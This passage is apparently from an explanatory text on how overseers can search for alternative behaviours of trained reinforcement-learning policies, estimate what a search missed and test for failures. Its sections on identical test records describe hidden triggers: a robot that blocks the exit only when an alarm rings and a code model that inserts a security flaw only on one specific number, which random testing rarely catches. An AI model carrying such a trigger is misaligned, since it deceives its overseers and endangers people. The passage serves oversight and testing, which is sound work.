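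The random search by Gröger and colleagues for nine known behaviours, described earlier, comes close to a recovery test. It succeeded mainly when many different changes to a model could produce the behaviour. In the 12 successful cases, 39 to 85 per cent of the scaled and rotated versions of a trained shift still worked. Among the eight models where the search found anything, this share was larger for a behaviour it found than for one it missed in 82 per cent of comparisons. Planted alternatives should therefore include some that only a narrow range of changes can produce, because a search is most likely to miss those.

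### Plotting new behaviours against budget

The overseer can also count the new kinds of behaviour found as the search goes on. If successive batches of 1,000 policies add 9, 4, 2, 1 and 0 new kinds, another batch of the same search will probably add few. If the fifth batch had instead added five, it would have been too early to stop.

For independent random draws, there is a simple estimate of the chance that the next draw will show something new:

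chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of draws

If 5 kinds of policy have appeared only once in 1,000 draws, the chance that the next draw will be a new kind is about 0.5 per cent, by the Good-Turing formula. The formula doesn't work for an archive search, because each new policy depends on the earlier ones.

A flat curve means that this search has stopped finding new kinds, though others may remain. A search around route A could level off after finding every small detour, while a search from random weights would immediately find a route on the other side of the building.

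### Estimating the number of unseen kinds

Two independent searches give an estimate of what both have missed. Suppose one search finds 12 kinds of behaviour and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. The second search found half of the first one's 12 kinds. If it also found half of all the kinds that exist, its 10 kinds imply a total of 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

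About four kinds would then remain unseen, though this estimate has a standard error of about 3 or 4 kinds because the numbers are so small. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. It is only an illustration here, since none of the studies named so far applies it to policies.

The formula assumes that a search is equally likely to find every kind of behaviour. In practice, some kinds are easy for both searches to find and others are hard for both. Both searches tend to find the easy kinds, which increases the overlap and usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 30 kinds, and each search has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 10 easy ones and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each search finds 11 kinds and the two have 8.3 in common, so the estimate is 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 15, which is half the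 true number.

The estimate can also be too high if the searches have opposite strengths. A local scan and a search from random weights might find almost none of the same alternatives, even if together they had found them all. The safest use of the estimate is as a warning. An estimate well above 16 suggests that the search should continue, but one of 16 or 17 doesn't show that it is complete. Two searches that use the same simulator and the same measure of difference will also both miss anything the simulator or the measure fails to capture.

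### Policies that match in every test

A search can find a policy without showing how it will behave later. The taxi networks described earlier behaved identically on five jobs but differently on seven. Suppose one delivery robot blocks the exit whenever the fire alarm rings and another never does. If the alarm never rings in testing, their records are the same, and the overseer can't tell which robot training has produced.

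Planting the first robot among the alternatives would reveal this gap, because the measure of difference couldn't distinguish it from the others. The overseer could then add alarms to the tests, but only if someone had thought of alarms as a possible trigger. Some triggers are too rare to find by trial and error. If a programming model inserts a security flaw only when its input contains one particular ten-digit number, a million tests with random ten-digit numbers have about one chance in 10,000 of including it.

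If the robot never blocks the exit in many randomly chosen deliveries, the overseer can put an upper bound on how often it might do so in deliveries of that kind, but not in conditions that the tests left out. For those conditions, the overseer needs evidence from inside the network or a safeguard that works whichever policy the robot has, such as a barrier that keeps it away from the exit.

### Searching for the adopted policy's own failures

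Quality-diversity testing keeps the adopted policy fixed and searches for starting situations in which it fails in different ways, whereas the search so far has varied the policy and kept the task the same. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) adapts MAP-Elites for this purpose. Each cell of the archive stores a starting situation instead of a policy, and the descriptors summarise what the fixed policy does from there. The search keeps the situation with the lowest return in each cell, because a pass-or-fail result gives too little information to guide it. A separate check records whether the policy failed.

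The researchers tested policies for three tasks. In the first, a spacecraft had to land after a random initial push, and the descriptors were its position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. In the second, a two-legged robot had to walk over 15 obstacles. In the third, a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger on a grid. Each method had 5,000 tests per task, and they repeated every experiment with ten seeds. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing did.

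| Task | MDPFuzz | Novelty search | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | about the same | up to 152% more | up to 206% more |
| Walking robot | 17% more | 56% more | 30% more |
| Taxi | 27% fewer | 23% fewer | up to 12% more |

MDPFuzz, an existing tool for testing policies, favours unfamiliar sequences of states. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) found that a simplified version without this preference did better in most cases, so MDPFuzz may be a weak baseline.

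Methods that found more failures did not always find more kinds of failure. The two quality-diversity methods filled clearly more cells with failures than random testing only on the spacecraft task, where MAP-Elites filled 189 per cent more and novelty search 138 per cent more. That advantage appeared only after about 2,000 tests, so a shorter experiment would have missed it. Here too, the number of kinds depends on the descriptor. By another measure, the failures on this task were less varied, since their final states were up to 30 per cent closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft first touched down in many different places but then hit the same edge of the landscape.

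The choice of descriptors also affected how many failures the search found. With four different pairs of descriptors for the walking robot, MAP-Elites beat random testing by 11.5 to 30 per cent, while novelty search ranged from about 20 per cent worse than random testing to 90 per cent better.

These experiments fixed all random events, so they could find only failures that occur with one particular seed. A later journal version, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, allows the same start to lead to different outcomes and uses that variation to define behaviour without knowledge of the task. It reports that quality-diversity search makes the failures more varied without significantly reducing their number. The 2024 paper made the stronger claim that the search also found more failures.

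### Using both kinds of search

When failure testing finds a starting situation from which the adopted policy fails, the overseer can run the alternatives from the same start. If one succeeds, the failure was avoidable and the designers have a possible replacement. If all fail, the situation may be impossible or the alternatives may share a weakness. For the walking robot, the researchers spaced the obstacles so that an optimal policy could always get past them, but designers seldom have such a guarantee outside a simulator.

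The situations that cause failures are also worth adding to the tests behind the map, because policies that behave alike in ordinary conditions may behave differently in them. But tests that are hard for one policy may be easy for another. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) note in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* that most testing methods tailor their tests to one policy, and that the relevance of those tests to other policies is unclear. If the designers decide to deploy B, they should therefore search for B's failures separately.

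Breaking a vase doesn't lower the robot's return, so a search for low returns can miss situations in which the robot breaks one. To find harms that the reward omits, the overseer has to search for them directly, by looking for the situations with the most broken vases or blocked exits.

### What to report

A claim such as "we found no harmful alternative" means little without details of how thorough the search was. The table shows what a report to an overseer should contain, with invented entries for the delivery robot.

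| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tolerance | 2 per cent of the best known return of 90, so at least 88.2 |
| Measure of difference | broken vases, blocked exits, and distance between whole trajectories |
| Budget | 5,000 policies from two local searches and one from random weights, with 25 episodes each; 2,000 fresh episodes for every policy reported |
| Recovery of planted alternatives | 14 of 20 overall, but none of the 4 on the far side of the pillar |
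| Untested conditions | fire alarms, wet floors, other robots, and any other building |

Returns and harm counts should come from the fresh episodes, not from the search. Any claim that the search found nothing should include the recovery rate for each type of alternative. In this example, the search found 70 per cent of the planted routes overall but none of those beyond the pillar. The list of untested conditions can include only those that someone has thought of, so people who know the building should review the list before the robot starts work.
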